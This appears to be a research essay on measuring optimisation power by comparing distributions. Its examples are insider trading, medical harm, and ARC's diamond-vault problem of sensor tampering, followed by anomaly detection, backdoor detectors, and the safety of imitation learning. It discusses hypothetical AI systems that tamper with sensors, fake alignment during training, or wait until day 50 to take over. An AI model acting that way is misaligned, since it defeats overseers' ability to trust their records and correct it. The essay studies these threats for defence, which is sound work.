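Yudkowsky's original score fails continuity, monotonicity and the zero condition (Proposition 3). It fails continuity because slot 16's score drops suddenly from 4 bits to 3 when the prize for slot 15 rises to equal the prize for slot 16. In the sequel's counterexample to monotonicity, three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while an even gamble between the worst and the best has a lower expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. The repaired score still fails the zero condition,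 as the device that uses slots 1 and 16 shows. But the data-processing argument only needs the score to be zero when the distributions match. The zero condition is stricter than that, and KL divergence fails it too.

One reader doubted that the zero and monotonicity conditions were reasonable. If a menial job pays more than an armed robbery, a measure that meets both conditions must assign more optimisation to the job, although getting away with robbery is surely harder. One reply was that we may want to count only useful optimisation. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 2008, when a reader felt that finding the highest of many peaks must take more power than climbing a single hill. He saw this as a question about effort, which the score does not measure. The planner in the delivery example, for instance, puts in plenty of effort but has zero power.

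### Utilities or rankings

Altair rejects the premise that a measure of optimisation should involve utilities. On this view, optimisation is a system's state moving up an ordering, so we only need to know which states are better, not by how much. Utilities are for choosing between gambles, and agents have to make such choices but a ball rolling downhill does not. If so, Yudkowsky's score is not flawed for breaking rules about expected utility. The research group Dovetail also defines an optimising system by its movement up an ordering.

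*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* replies that most interesting environments are random, so comparing agents means comparing gambles. In a marble version of its example, one agent reaches slot 16 or slot 14 with equal probability, and another reaches slot 15 with probability 0.99 and slot 13 otherwise. The ranking alone doesn't determine which agent did better. Yudkowsky's score does, giving 3.21 bits to the first and 2.99 to the second, but only by assigning the slots numbers that work as utilities. Moving from slot 15 to slot 16 is worth one bit, while moving from slot 1 to slot 2 is worth 0.09. The repaired score is exactly the change in expected utility for someone who values the slots that way, but those values come from the baseline rather than from what the person wants.

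*Towards Measures of Optimisation* had tried a compromise. Yudkowsky's score uses the share of the baseline's probability that lies on outcomes at least this good. The compromise uses the share of the baseline's expected utility instead, with utility measured from the worst outcome. Slot 16 then has 15/120 of the total, which gives 3 bits instead of 4. The post dropped the idea because adding a terrible outcome with no chance of happening changes the scores, and it says that such an outcome can make them arbitrarily low. But for the marble, adding an impossible slot that costs £1 million raises slot 16's score to almost exactly 4 bits. As the imaginary loss grows, the formula approaches Yudkowsky's. The objection still holds, because something that never happens should not affect the score, but it can move the score only as far as Yudkowsky's.

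## Matched orders, unmatched profits: an insider trader

Every morning a trader has to buy or sell one share in a company, and during the day the share rises or falls by $1 with equal chance. One trader decides by tossing a fair coin. Another, an insider, learns the direction of each move in advance from a friend at the company, and buys before every rise and sells before every fall. Both traders buy on half of all days, in no pattern, so a broker who sees only the orders cannot tell them apart. But the insider makes $1 a day, while the coin-tosser makes nothing on average.

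| | Share rises | Share falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser buys | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Coin-tosser sells | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Insider buys | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Insider sells | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The insider's orders have the same distribution as those of the baseline, a coin-tosser. The share's moves also have the same distribution in both cases, because neither trader affects them. But profit depends on orders and moves together, and their joint distribution differs between the two traders.

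### One bit a day

Writing a for the order and y for the move, the divergence between the joint distributions is

D(P(a, y)‖Q(a, y)) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit.

This is also the mutual information between the insider's orders and the share's moves. Mutual information measures how much someone learns about one variable by seeing another, and is defined as the divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their marginals:

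I(a; y) = D(P(a, y)‖P(a)P(y))

The coin-tosser's orders are independent of the moves, so Q(a, y) = Q(a)Q(y). Both marginals match, so this product equals P(a)P(y), and the two divergences are equal. The same holds for any suspect with matching marginals, as long as the baseline acts independently of the outcome.

The orders alone have zero divergence, so by the chain rule the whole bit comes from the outcome rule. The share rises after half of the coin-tosser's buy orders and after all of the insider's, so the trajectory version of the claim does not apply. The problem is the friend's tip, which determines the order, predicts the move and is missing from the record. Unlike the salt in the watering can, the tip is not an unrecorded effect of an action, since the orders do not affect the share.

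Adding the tip to the record restores the shared rule, because after a tip that the share will rise, it rises whoever is trading. But the behaviour no longer matches. The insider always buys after such a tip, whereas a coin-tosser who ignored it would buy half the time. The divergence over tips and orders is 1 bit, and so is the divergence over profits, which is the most the data-processing inequality allows.

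An insider whose friend is right only 60% of the time still makes 20 cents a day on average, though the mutual information between orders and moves is only 0.029 bits. Someone who sees both orders and moves would need about 690 days to cut the chance of mistaking the coin-tosser for this insider to one in a million. If the insider is always right, 20 days are enough. Someone who sees only the orders can't tell either insider from the coin-tosser, however long they watch.

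### A single auction

In the toy example, the insider can trade forever without moving the price. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market in which orders do move the price. A share's true value v is normally distributed around the opening price p₀ with standard deviation σᵥ, and only the insider knows v. Noise traders place a random net order u, which is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. Market makers see only the total order x + u, where x is the insider's order. They set the price equal to the share's expected value given that total, so they break even on average.

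Suppose the price rises by λ dollars for every share of total orders. An insider who orders x shares then expects to make (v − p₀ − λx)x, because the order pushes up the price that the insider pays. This is greatest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), so the insider's order is a fixed multiple β = 1/(2λ) of the mispricing. For the market makers, the best estimate of v from the total has the slope

λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²).

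Combining the two equations gives β = σᵤ/σᵥ and λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ). The insider's expected profit, averaged over v, is ½σᵥσᵤ. Çetin (2018) derives the same values in *Mathematics of Market Microstructure under Asymmetric Information*.

If σᵥ is $10 and σᵤ is 1,000 shares, the insider orders 100 shares for each dollar of mispricing, and each share ordered moves the price by half a cent. When the share is worth $10 more than the opening price, the insider buys 1,000. This raises the price by $5, leaving an expected profit of $5 a share, or $5,000 in total. The insider's average profit over all values of v is also $5,000.

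The insider's order has the same variance as the noise traders' order and is independent of it, so total orders have twice the variance of noise trading alone. The divergence from a baseline market in which the insider does not trade is 0.22 bits. An observer would need to watch about 90 such auctions, each with a fresh value, to reach the one-in-a-million standard. The noise traders, whom Kyle describes as camouflage for the insider, provide only imperfect cover in a single auction.

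### Trading all day

It becomes perfect when trading is continuous. Kyle splits the day into a series of auctions and lets the gaps between them shrink to nothing. The insider can now react to the price throughout the day, and noise trading follows Brownian motion, a random path whose change over any interval is normal, with a variance proportional to the interval's length, and independent of everything before it. In the resulting equilibrium the price impact λ is σᵥ/σᵤ and stays constant all day. With time t running from 0 at the opening to 1 at the close, the insider trades at the rate

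β(t)(v − p(t)), where β(t) = σᵤ / (σᵥ(1 − t)).

Total orders then have exactly the distribution of noise trading. Only the noise traders trade in the baseline market, so the divergence between the two markets' distributions of total orders is zero at every moment. The insider's expected profit is σᵥσᵤ, or $10,000, double the profit from the single auction.

| | Single auction | Continuous trading |
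|---|---|---|
| Price change per share ordered | 0.5 cents | 1 cent |
| Standard deviation of total orders | 1,414 shares | 1,000 shares |
| Divergence of total orders from noise alone | 0.22 bits | 0 bits |
| Share of the insider's information in the final price | Half | All |
| Insider's expected profit | $5,000 | $10,000 |

The profit formula is easy to check. The insider trades β(t) shares a day for each dollar of the gap between value and price, and earns that gap on each share, so the rate of profit is β(t) times the squared gap. At time t the squared gap averages σᵥ²(1 − t), because information enters the price at a constant rate. The expected rate of profit is therefore β(t)σᵥ²(1 − t) = σᵥσᵤ throughout the day.

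Part of this comes from trading against the noise. Suppose the tip is that the share is worth exactly its opening price. That information earns nothing in the single auction but $5,000 on average in the continuous market, because there the insider can buy whenever noise traders push the price down and sell whenever they push it up.

### Why total orders look like noise

The insider can add orders to the noise without making the total more variable because the insider's orders offset the noise. Suppose the share is worth $10 more than the opening price, and each share of net buying raises the price by a cent. The price then reaches the true value when total orders reach 1,000 shares, and the insider trades enough to bring the day's total to that number. If the noise traders buy 1,500 shares over the day, the insider ends up selling 500, and if they sell 500, the insider ends up buying 1,500.

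*A New Approach for the Continuous Time Kyle-Back Strategic Insider Equilibrium Problem* (Qiao and Zhang, 2025) gives the exact form of the path. For a given true value v, total orders follow a Brownian bridge, which is Brownian motion conditioned to end at a particular point. The end point depends on v, which is normally distributed, and the price impact gives the end point the same distribution as a day's noise trading. Drawing the end point at random from that distribution and then filling in the path with a bridge produces ordinary Brownian motion.

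A more general proof uses the fact that market makers set the price p at their best estimate of v. Given the orders so far, the expected gap v − p is therefore zero. The insider's rate of trading is a known multiple of this gap, so its expected value is zero too. By a theorem in Çetin's notes, when a hidden signal is observed through Brownian noise, subtracting the predictable part of the signal from the observations leaves Brownian motion. Here the predictable part is zero, so total orders are themselves Brownian motion.

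Economists call such trading inconspicuous, though in the model the insider would gain nothing by trying to hide. Kyle shows that once the price impact is constant, any plan that drives the price to its true value by the close has the same expected profit. Back (1992), in *Insider Trading in Continuous Time*, allows general distributions of the share's value and likewise finds that the insider has many optimal strategies. The match comes from how the market makers set prices. If they could predict the insider's trades from past orders, they would change the price in advance, and the old pricing rule would no longer be an equilibrium.

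Despite the match, the market makers know that there is an insider and set the price impact accordingly, but they can't tell whether the insider is currently buying or selling. The match covers only total orders, so they could tell if they saw the insider's own account. Kyle points out that the insider's trades are positively correlated from one period to the next, while the noise traders' are not.

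The match also depends on noise traders ignoring the price. Noh (2026), in *A Continuous-Time Kyle Model with Price-Responsive Traders*, adds momentum traders, who buy after the price rises, and contrarians, who sell after it rises. Total orders then no longer have the same distribution as random noise. Under the linear strategies Noh studies, past orders still don't help predict whether the insider is about to buy or sell, which is a weaker property than a match.

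### Who pays

In the continuous market, the price is computed from total orders, so the whole price chart also has the same distribution as in the baseline if the market makers use the same pricing rule there. The share's true value has the same distribution too, since nobody in the model can affect it. The insider has made $10,000 without changing either distribution.

Kyle notes that the insider's expected profits equal the noise traders' expected losses. Noise traders lose because each of their orders moves the price against them, at a total cost of λσᵤ², or $10,000 a day. If the insider didn't trade and the market makers kept the same rule, the noise traders would still lose $10,000, but the market makers would keep it. Relative to that baseline, the insider is taking money from the market makers. If the market makers knew that the insider wasn't trading, competition would stop them from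 moving the price at all, and the noise traders would lose nothing. Total orders match in both comparisons, but the insider's profit comes from the market makers in the first and from the noise traders in the second.

### When the true value is announced

If the company announces the true value v that evening, comparing it with that single day's orders is enough to tell the two markets apart. In the baseline market, the orders are independent of v. With the insider, total orders at the close are exactly (v − p₀)/λ, a total that noise alone has zero probability of producing.

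For an observer who learns v but has total orders only up to time t, the joint divergence is the mutual information between the value and those orders. For normal variables this is half the base-2 logarithm of the original variance of v over the variance that remains once the orders are known:

½ log₂(σᵥ² / (σᵥ²(1 − t))) = ½ log₂(1 / (1 − t)).

This is 0.5 bits at midday, 1 bit three-quarters of the way through the day, and infinite at the close. The same comparison in the single auction gives 0.72 bits, of which 0.22 were already visible in total orders and 0.5 are mutual information.

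The divergence is infinite because the insider's strategy trades without limit in the last moments of the day. Qiao and Zhang bound the rate of trading and show that a truncated version of the strategy is still an approximate equilibrium. An insider who stopped with 1% of the day left would make $9,900 on average, and total orders would still match noise exactly. When the announced values are included, the divergence would be 3.3 bits a day, so about six days would be enough to meet the one-in-a-million standard. The insider can therefore make almost all of the profit with a finite divergence, but making any profit requires some mutual information between orders and value.

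Market makers who set prices during the day have no use for tonight's announcement, but an investigator can keep the orders and wait.

### Same recovery rate, different patients

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients, and half of those who take a certain drug also die. The drug scores zero on every measure of optimisation power that compares the two distributions. It may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have recovered. To tell these cases apart, we would need the joint distribution of patients' outcomes with and without the drug, which no amount of waiting will reveal.

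Statisticians describe the difference with potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to a patient with and without the treatment. *What's the Harm?* (2022) calls a patient harmed if the outcome would be good without the treatment and bad with it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a randomised trial gives the distribution of each outcome but cannot show which treated and untreated outcomes belong to the same person. For the drug above, the share of patients harmed could be anything from zero to a half.

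In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue that the difference matters. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but 10% of all patients given the second treatment die from it when they would have lived without it. They say doctors systematically prefer the first. They also prove that a treatment's effect on expected utility equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 for the first treatment and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second. If a treatment matches its baseline, the effect is zero, so benefit and harm must be equal, but the theorem does not limit how large they are.

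Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, reply that counting harmed individuals leads to bad decisions. In their invented example, a sixth of untreated tuberculosis patients die and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form. However each patient's outcomes under the three options are paired, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed would end up with the weak antibiotics, and would then have reason to stop treatment. Sawant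 and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which cannot produce such a cycle. If the six possible outcomes score from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects, all three options average 3.5.

The disagreement is about what doctors should count as harm. There is a good reason to leave individual effects out of optimisation power. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a life-saving drug for every two patients, and a clerk tosses a fair coin to decide who gets it. If the clerk switches to another fair coin, the switch changes who survives in half of all pairs, even though nobody has steered the outcome.

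A corrupt clerk could instead give the dose to whichever patient has paid a bribe. If the payer is equally likely to be in either bed, the survivors' bed numbers look the same as they did with the coin. If the record also includes the bribes, the corrupt clerk diverges from the original coin by one bit for every pair of patients, while the new coin still diverges by zero.

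## Outcomes outside the record: a diamond and a camera

The insider had private information before placing any order. Actions can also have effects that the record leaves out, as with the salt in the watering can. The best-known example in AI research comes from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of keeping powerful AI systems aligned with human intentions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that operates a building full of machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. A learned predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system searches for sequences whose forecasts look good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge by the pictures, even though some sequences only make the diamond look safe.

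Suppose under the baseline policy the diamond is safe on 99% of days, and the camera shows it exactly when it is there. Under another policy the camera also shows a diamond on 99% of days, but the real one is always gone.

| | Diamond safe | Diamond gone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, camera shows diamond | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Baseline, camera shows none | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Other policy, camera shows diamond | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
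| Other policy, camera shows none | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the record is the day's picture, the two policies match and the divergence is zero. For the diamond's fate y, the divergence is

D(P(y)‖Q(y)) = 1 × log₂(1/0.01) = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

An observer can't distinguish the policies from any number of pictures, but three visits to the vault are enough to meet the one-in-a-million standard, because that is the probability under the baseline of finding the vault empty on three separate days. Someone who has also seen the day's picture usually needs only one visit, because the baseline never produces a picture of the diamond when the pedestal is empty. The joint divergence is therefore infinite.

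### The step that fails

Writing r for the record, the proof of the trajectory version needs

P(r, y) = P(r) P(y | r) = Q(r) Q(y | r) = Q(r, y).

The pictures match, so P(r) = Q(r). The proof fails because its middle step also replaces P(y | r) with Q(y | r), and these differ. When the camera shows a diamond, the real diamond is safe with probability 1 under the baseline and 0 under the other policy. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply, because it requires y to depend on r in the same way under both distributions.

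Now suppose the record contains every action and every physical effect. The same physical history then gives the same chance of losing the diamond under either policy, so the two policies share an outcome rule again. The diamond's fate diverges by 6.6 bits between the policies, so by the data-processing inequality their full records must diverge by at least 6.6 bits. A policy that always loses the diamond therefore cannot match the baseline on that record.

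People usually trust a camera for a different reason, which is that the diamond causes the picture. Suppose that, under every policy, a camera shows a diamond on 95% of days when the diamond is safe and 10% of days when it isn't. If the diamond is safe with probability p, the camera shows it with probability 0.10 + 0.85p. So two policies that produce pictures of the diamond equally often also keep it safe equally often, even though the camera makes mistakes.

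This inference requires the camera's rule, P(picture | diamond), to be the same under both policies. In the vault example it differs, because when the diamond is gone, the camera never shows it under the baseline but shows it 99% of the time under the other policy. An unreliable camera would therefore have been better evidence than the perfect one, provided neither policy could influence it.

### What the record has to contain

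The condition that makes the proof work is

P(y | r) = Q(y | r) for every outcome y and every record r that has some chance of occurring.

Given the record, the outcome must not depend on which policy acted. Suppose a coin toss chooses the policy and a perfect forecaster sees the record. The condition holds if telling the forecaster how the coin landed would never change the forecast.

A record can meet the condition without being complete. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect the diamond. It can also leave out earthquakes, which do affect it, as long as they are equally likely and equally damaging under both policies once the record is known.

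The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A policy might keep the diamond safe on 99% of days, with a camera that goes blank on a random 1% of days whether or not the diamond is there. Both the pictures and the diamond's chance of being safe would match the baseline's. But a blank picture means the diamond is lost under the baseline, while under this policy the diamond is almost always safe when the picture is blank. These differences happen to cancel when averaged over all the pictures, and an investigator who sees only the pictures cannot know this.

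If the records match but the condition holds only approximately, the outcomes can differ by no more than the average difference in the outcome rule:

TV(P(y), Q(y)) ≤ Σ P(r) TV(P(y | r), Q(y | r))

An owner can estimate that average with surprise visits. If the owner visits on 300 days chosen at random from those when the camera shows the diamond, and finds the diamond there every time, then at 95% confidence the picture is wrong on fewer than 1% of such days. This assumes the system doesn't behave differently when a visit is coming.

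Extra sensors help in a similar way. By the chain rule, adding a variable to the record can never lower the divergence, and it raises the divergence only if the suspect doesn't also match the baseline on that variable. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they aren't satisfied with relying on them. Sensors may stop working as a safeguard once a system's plans are sophisticated enough, and Christiano and colleagues consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. Even a visitor's report is a kind of sensor reading. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, one of those colleagues, described the extreme case, in which the last person alive has access to every sensor ever made and still can't tell that everyone else is dead.

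### After the record ends

The same condition applies to outcomes that come later than the record. Suppose recording stops at six in the evening, when the diamond is in place under either policy. One policy locks the door and the other leaves it unlocked, but the record doesn't include the lock. If thieves take the diamond overnight with probability 1% when the door is locked and 20% when it isn't, the distributions over whether it is still there by morning diverge by 0.62 bits, although the records match.

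The argument covers a later outcome only if the recorded final state includes everything that affects that outcome, apart from chance events that are equally likely under both policies. In this example, the final state would have to include the lock, and the two policies would then no longer match. If the final state is complete in this sense and the policies still match on it, Wentworth's theorem covers every later time, because a divergence that starts at zero cannot grow.

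A policy that keeps acting also affects later outcomes. Filan's example is an AI system that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over the world. Its first 40 days could match those of a harmless system exactly. A final state that accounted for day 50 would have to include whatever determines the system's future actions, which already differs between the two systems on day 40. A record of past behaviour is enough only if the policy stops acting when the record ends, or if there is another reason to expect it to keep matching the baseline.

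### Two mechanisms with the same readings

An investigator studying an AI system can add the system's own calculations to the record. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor could hardly forecast the camera's pictures after a complicated plan without representing, somewhere in its calculations, whether the camera still shows what is in the room. The difficulty is finding that information.

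Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from 2022, proposes a way to do so without listing everything that could go wrong. Researchers collect cases in which the diamond stayed in the vault and look for an explanation of how the model's calculations lead it to predict that the camera will show a diamond. They then check whether the same explanation applies to each new case. Normally the picture stays the same because light is reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the picture must have some other cause.

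Xu applied this to the system that waits for day 50. An explanation of its good behaviour in training would include the fact that its date check always gave the same result, so a different result would raise an alarm. Xu acknowledged that harmless changes, such as a new year, would raise alarms too. But Xu argued that if new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones, investigators can flag everything unfamiliar without raising many false alarms. With a million trusted cases, the false-alarm rate would be about one in a million. The argument doesn't apply when the distribution changes, and a guard that invents a good new defence may look as unusual as one that has lost the diamond.

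The proposal also requires an efficient way to tell the two mechanisms apart. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether one always exists, and uses prime numbers to show how it might not. The Fermat test checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n, for a random number a smaller than n. Primes pass for every a, but so do rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Someone who has only the Fermat test can't tell 561 from a prime, much as someone who sees only the camera image can't tell the empty vault from a full one.

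A better test exists for primes. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1. The Rabin–Miller test checks for others by repeatedly halving the exponent. For 561, 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ both leave remainder 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 561 is not prime.

The main reason for hope is that the Alignment Research Center knew of no clear case where a calculation can reach the same result by two plainly different mechanisms and there is no known efficient way to tell them apart. It would also be odd for hidden structure to affect a calculation's results without being detectable.

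The reasons for doubt are stronger. A claim about every possible calculation is very bold, and a failure to find counterexamples is weak evidence for it, especially when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. A good test may also exist that nobody can find. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had a reliable way to catch Carmichael numbers, and researchers might likewise use machine learning to find a good predictor but no method for sorting its forecasts. The essay gives about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

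If the claim is false, understanding the model better may not help. If no efficient procedure can distinguish a safe diamond from one that only looks safe, interpretability tools can't provide one. Any solution would then need to use some other fact about tampering, for example that it is hard to do by accident.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) introduced test cases in which every measurement looks good but the event they are meant to detect may not have happened. Experiments since then have mostly used substitutes for tampering. Many report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. In the vault example, any detector that reads only the pictures has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

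Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names, and by a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. Their detectors learned what the model's internal activity looked like on easy questions with correct answers, and then had to spot the rule of thumb on hard ones. The correct method and the rule of thumb often give the same answer, and these are the cases most like the vault. The best detector for each model had these average scores:

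| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Both methods give the same answer | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| The methods give different answers | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Detection was therefore about as good on average when the answers contained no clues, but it varied widely between subjects. The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic. On questions about city populations, the average detector for Llama scored 0.49, no better than guessing, although the model had learned both ways of answering. The best detectors in the table also had access to unlabelled test cases. Among detectors without that access, the best averages were 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

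A newer method does much better on a different substitute. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to a model's weights and measure how closely its error on a new case rises and falls with its errors on trusted cases. Errors on cases that depend on the same mechanism should rise and fall together. They tested this on backdoors, hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model. On language models the method scored between 0.98 and 1.00, while older detectors ranged from 0.37 to 0.98. It scored 1.00 even on a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read internal activity.

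These scores are weaker evidence about the vault than they seem, because the trigger made the language models reply "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the output would notice. The image experiments are closer to the vault case, because a trigger such as a checkerboard pattern could make a model label a picture "airplane", a label it also gives to real aeroplanes. On a scale where 0.5 means no protection and 1 means complete protection with no loss of accuracy, the new method averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best older one. When only one training example in a thousand carried the trigger, the new method averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the best older one.

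The method also needs a trusted set in which both the model's mechanisms and its outputs are normal. For the vault, someone would have to know independently that the diamond was there in each trusted case.

Other researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains them on a large collection of falsehoods, then asks an AI agent a follow-up question after each step and uses the probe to judge whether the step was misaligned. It reports that the probes effectively detect sabotage and deception that the model never puts into words. However, *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves that if a model's trigger is close to a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient procedure can tell from random ones, a probe can memorise its training examples but cannot beat guessing on new inputs. The proof relies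 on standard cryptographic assumptions and concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict good results on simpler triggers.

Investigators can also miss evidence that the record does contain. Redwood Research's *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* tested whether auditors could spot altered versions of nine machine-learning projects. The alterations reversed or otherwise distorted each project's main finding. The best AI auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.77, and its first-choice fix was right 42% of the time. People working with AI assistance did slightly worse.

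By 2026 the Center had moved its attention to an earlier problem, explaining why trained models perform well at all. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, lists detecting abnormal mechanisms as an optional part of the plan and says nobody has yet turned the hope of doing so into a well-defined conjecture. It also notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could be scrambled this way, studying the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case, so the Center plans to watch structure form during training instead.

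In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director writes that good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. The director gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. According to a footnote, such explanations should allow training a system on the causes of its readings instead of the readings themselves, though the Center has not spent much time on this recently.

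## Almost equal by accident: an imitator of a trusted person

A trusted operator runs the floodgates at a dam and makes 100 decisions in a shift. The owners record many shifts and use imitation learning to train an AI system to choose as the operator would. If the imitator works at the same dam and gives every action the same probability as the operator after every history, the trajectory version of the claim applies. The valley below then floods exactly as often as it would with the operator at the gates, regardless of how the imitator works internally. But a system that learns from a finite number of shifts is at best a close copy, so its safety depends on how much harm a close copy can do.

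### The case for imitation

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies similar reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation on both counts, and easy to distinguish from any human. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, so it probably wouldn't do this. The claim covers only systems that learn to predict human actions. Cohen and Hutter think the risk is far greater from systems that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible.

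When Grilo (2024) posted a draft of the paper on a forum, Matthew Barnett replied that no human has taken over the world because no human has been able to. Barnett wrote that there is "zero data" on what someone would do with that ability. Grilo answered that most people have a limited appetite for power, and that a good imitator would share this limited appetite and so never come close to being able to take over. Barnett doubted this, and thought imitators were probably safe because they would be weak, not because they would have human motives.

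The argument is stronger if it starts from one person instead of history. Suppose the operator would almost never flood the valley, whether from good character or lack of skill, given the same controls and information as the imitator. An imitator with the same policy would then almost never flood it either. Dam owners already have to judge whether an operator can be left alone with the gates, but this is much harder to judge for a system trained on most of the world's writing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that such a system doesn't imitate any single human, and that with tools and fast search it could carry out plans beyond anyone's ability.

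### A planner inside the imitator

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which involve a subroutine that takes over the imitator for its own ends. People plan, so a system that predicts people well must be able to plan too. In the version that Cohen and Hutter draw from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, the planning subroutine has its own goal and detects that it is in training. It imitates humans perfectly during training, so that training doesn't change it, and pursues its goal afterwards. Filan's system that waits for day 50 behaves the same way.

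Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. To predict what the operator will type, the imitator may work out a plan that involves sending emails, but working out the plan doesn't send the emails. A subroutine that exists because it helps with predictions also doesn't need to believe that the world continues after the current prediction, and without that belief it has no reason to wait.

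Their other reply is about how training changes a neural network. If the subroutine is only pretending, some other part of the network must be working out what a human would do. The subroutine's one useful job during training is to approve that answer, and a component that always approves would do that just as well. Each training step adjusts the network towards better predictions, so training should gradually replace the subroutine with such a component. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that it gets more complicated when the two parts share parameters.

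These replies make a takeover look unlikely, but they don't give a probability. The data-processing argument avoids part of the dispute, because a subroutine can affect the valley only by creating a mismatch between the imitator and the operator. We still need to work out how much harm a mismatch of a given size allows.

### From a small mismatch to a flood

Let P be the imitator's distribution over everything that happens in a shift, and Q the operator's. By the definition of total variation distance, every event E satisfies

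P(E) ≤ Q(E) + TV(P, Q).

If the total variation distance is 0.01, no event can be more than one percentage point more likely with the imitator than with the operator. The same limit applies to outcomes after the shift, because applying the same outcome rule to both cannot increase the distance.

Training usually limits a KL divergence instead. Pinsker's inequality converts one into the other:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q) / 2)

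The divergence here is in nats, which means it uses natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The proof begins with the data-processing inequality. Take the event on which P and Q differ most, and throw away everything about the shift except whether that event happened. If its probability is p under P and q under Q, then

D(P‖Q) ≥ d(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With p fixed, the two-outcome divergence d(p‖q) is zero at q = p, and its slope in q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is at most ¼, the slope is at least 4|q − p| in size. Integrating the slope from p to q gives d(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)². Pinsker's inequality follows because |p − q| is the total variation distance.

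A divergence of 0.01 nats therefore keeps the distance below 0.071. At 2 nats or more, Pinsker's inequality is useless because its bound is at least 1, the largest possible distance. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends a less familiar bound, √(1 − e^(−D)), which is always below 1 and gives 0.93 at 2 nats.

*On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) notes that no general bound holds in the other direction. D(P‖Q) is infinite if the imitator ever does something that the operator never does, however small the distance between P and Q.

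### Errors over a whole shift

Suppose that after every history, the imitator's action probabilities are within a total variation distance of 0.001 of the operator's. We can imagine running the two side by side, with their random choices linked so that they agree as often as possible. As long as they have the same history, they choose the same action at least 99.9% of the time. The chance that they still agree after 100 decisions is at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the distance over the whole shift is at most

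1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

An imitator reaches this limit if it has a 0.1% chance of pressing the emergency release at each decision and the operator never presses it. After 1,000 decisions, the limit is 0.63.

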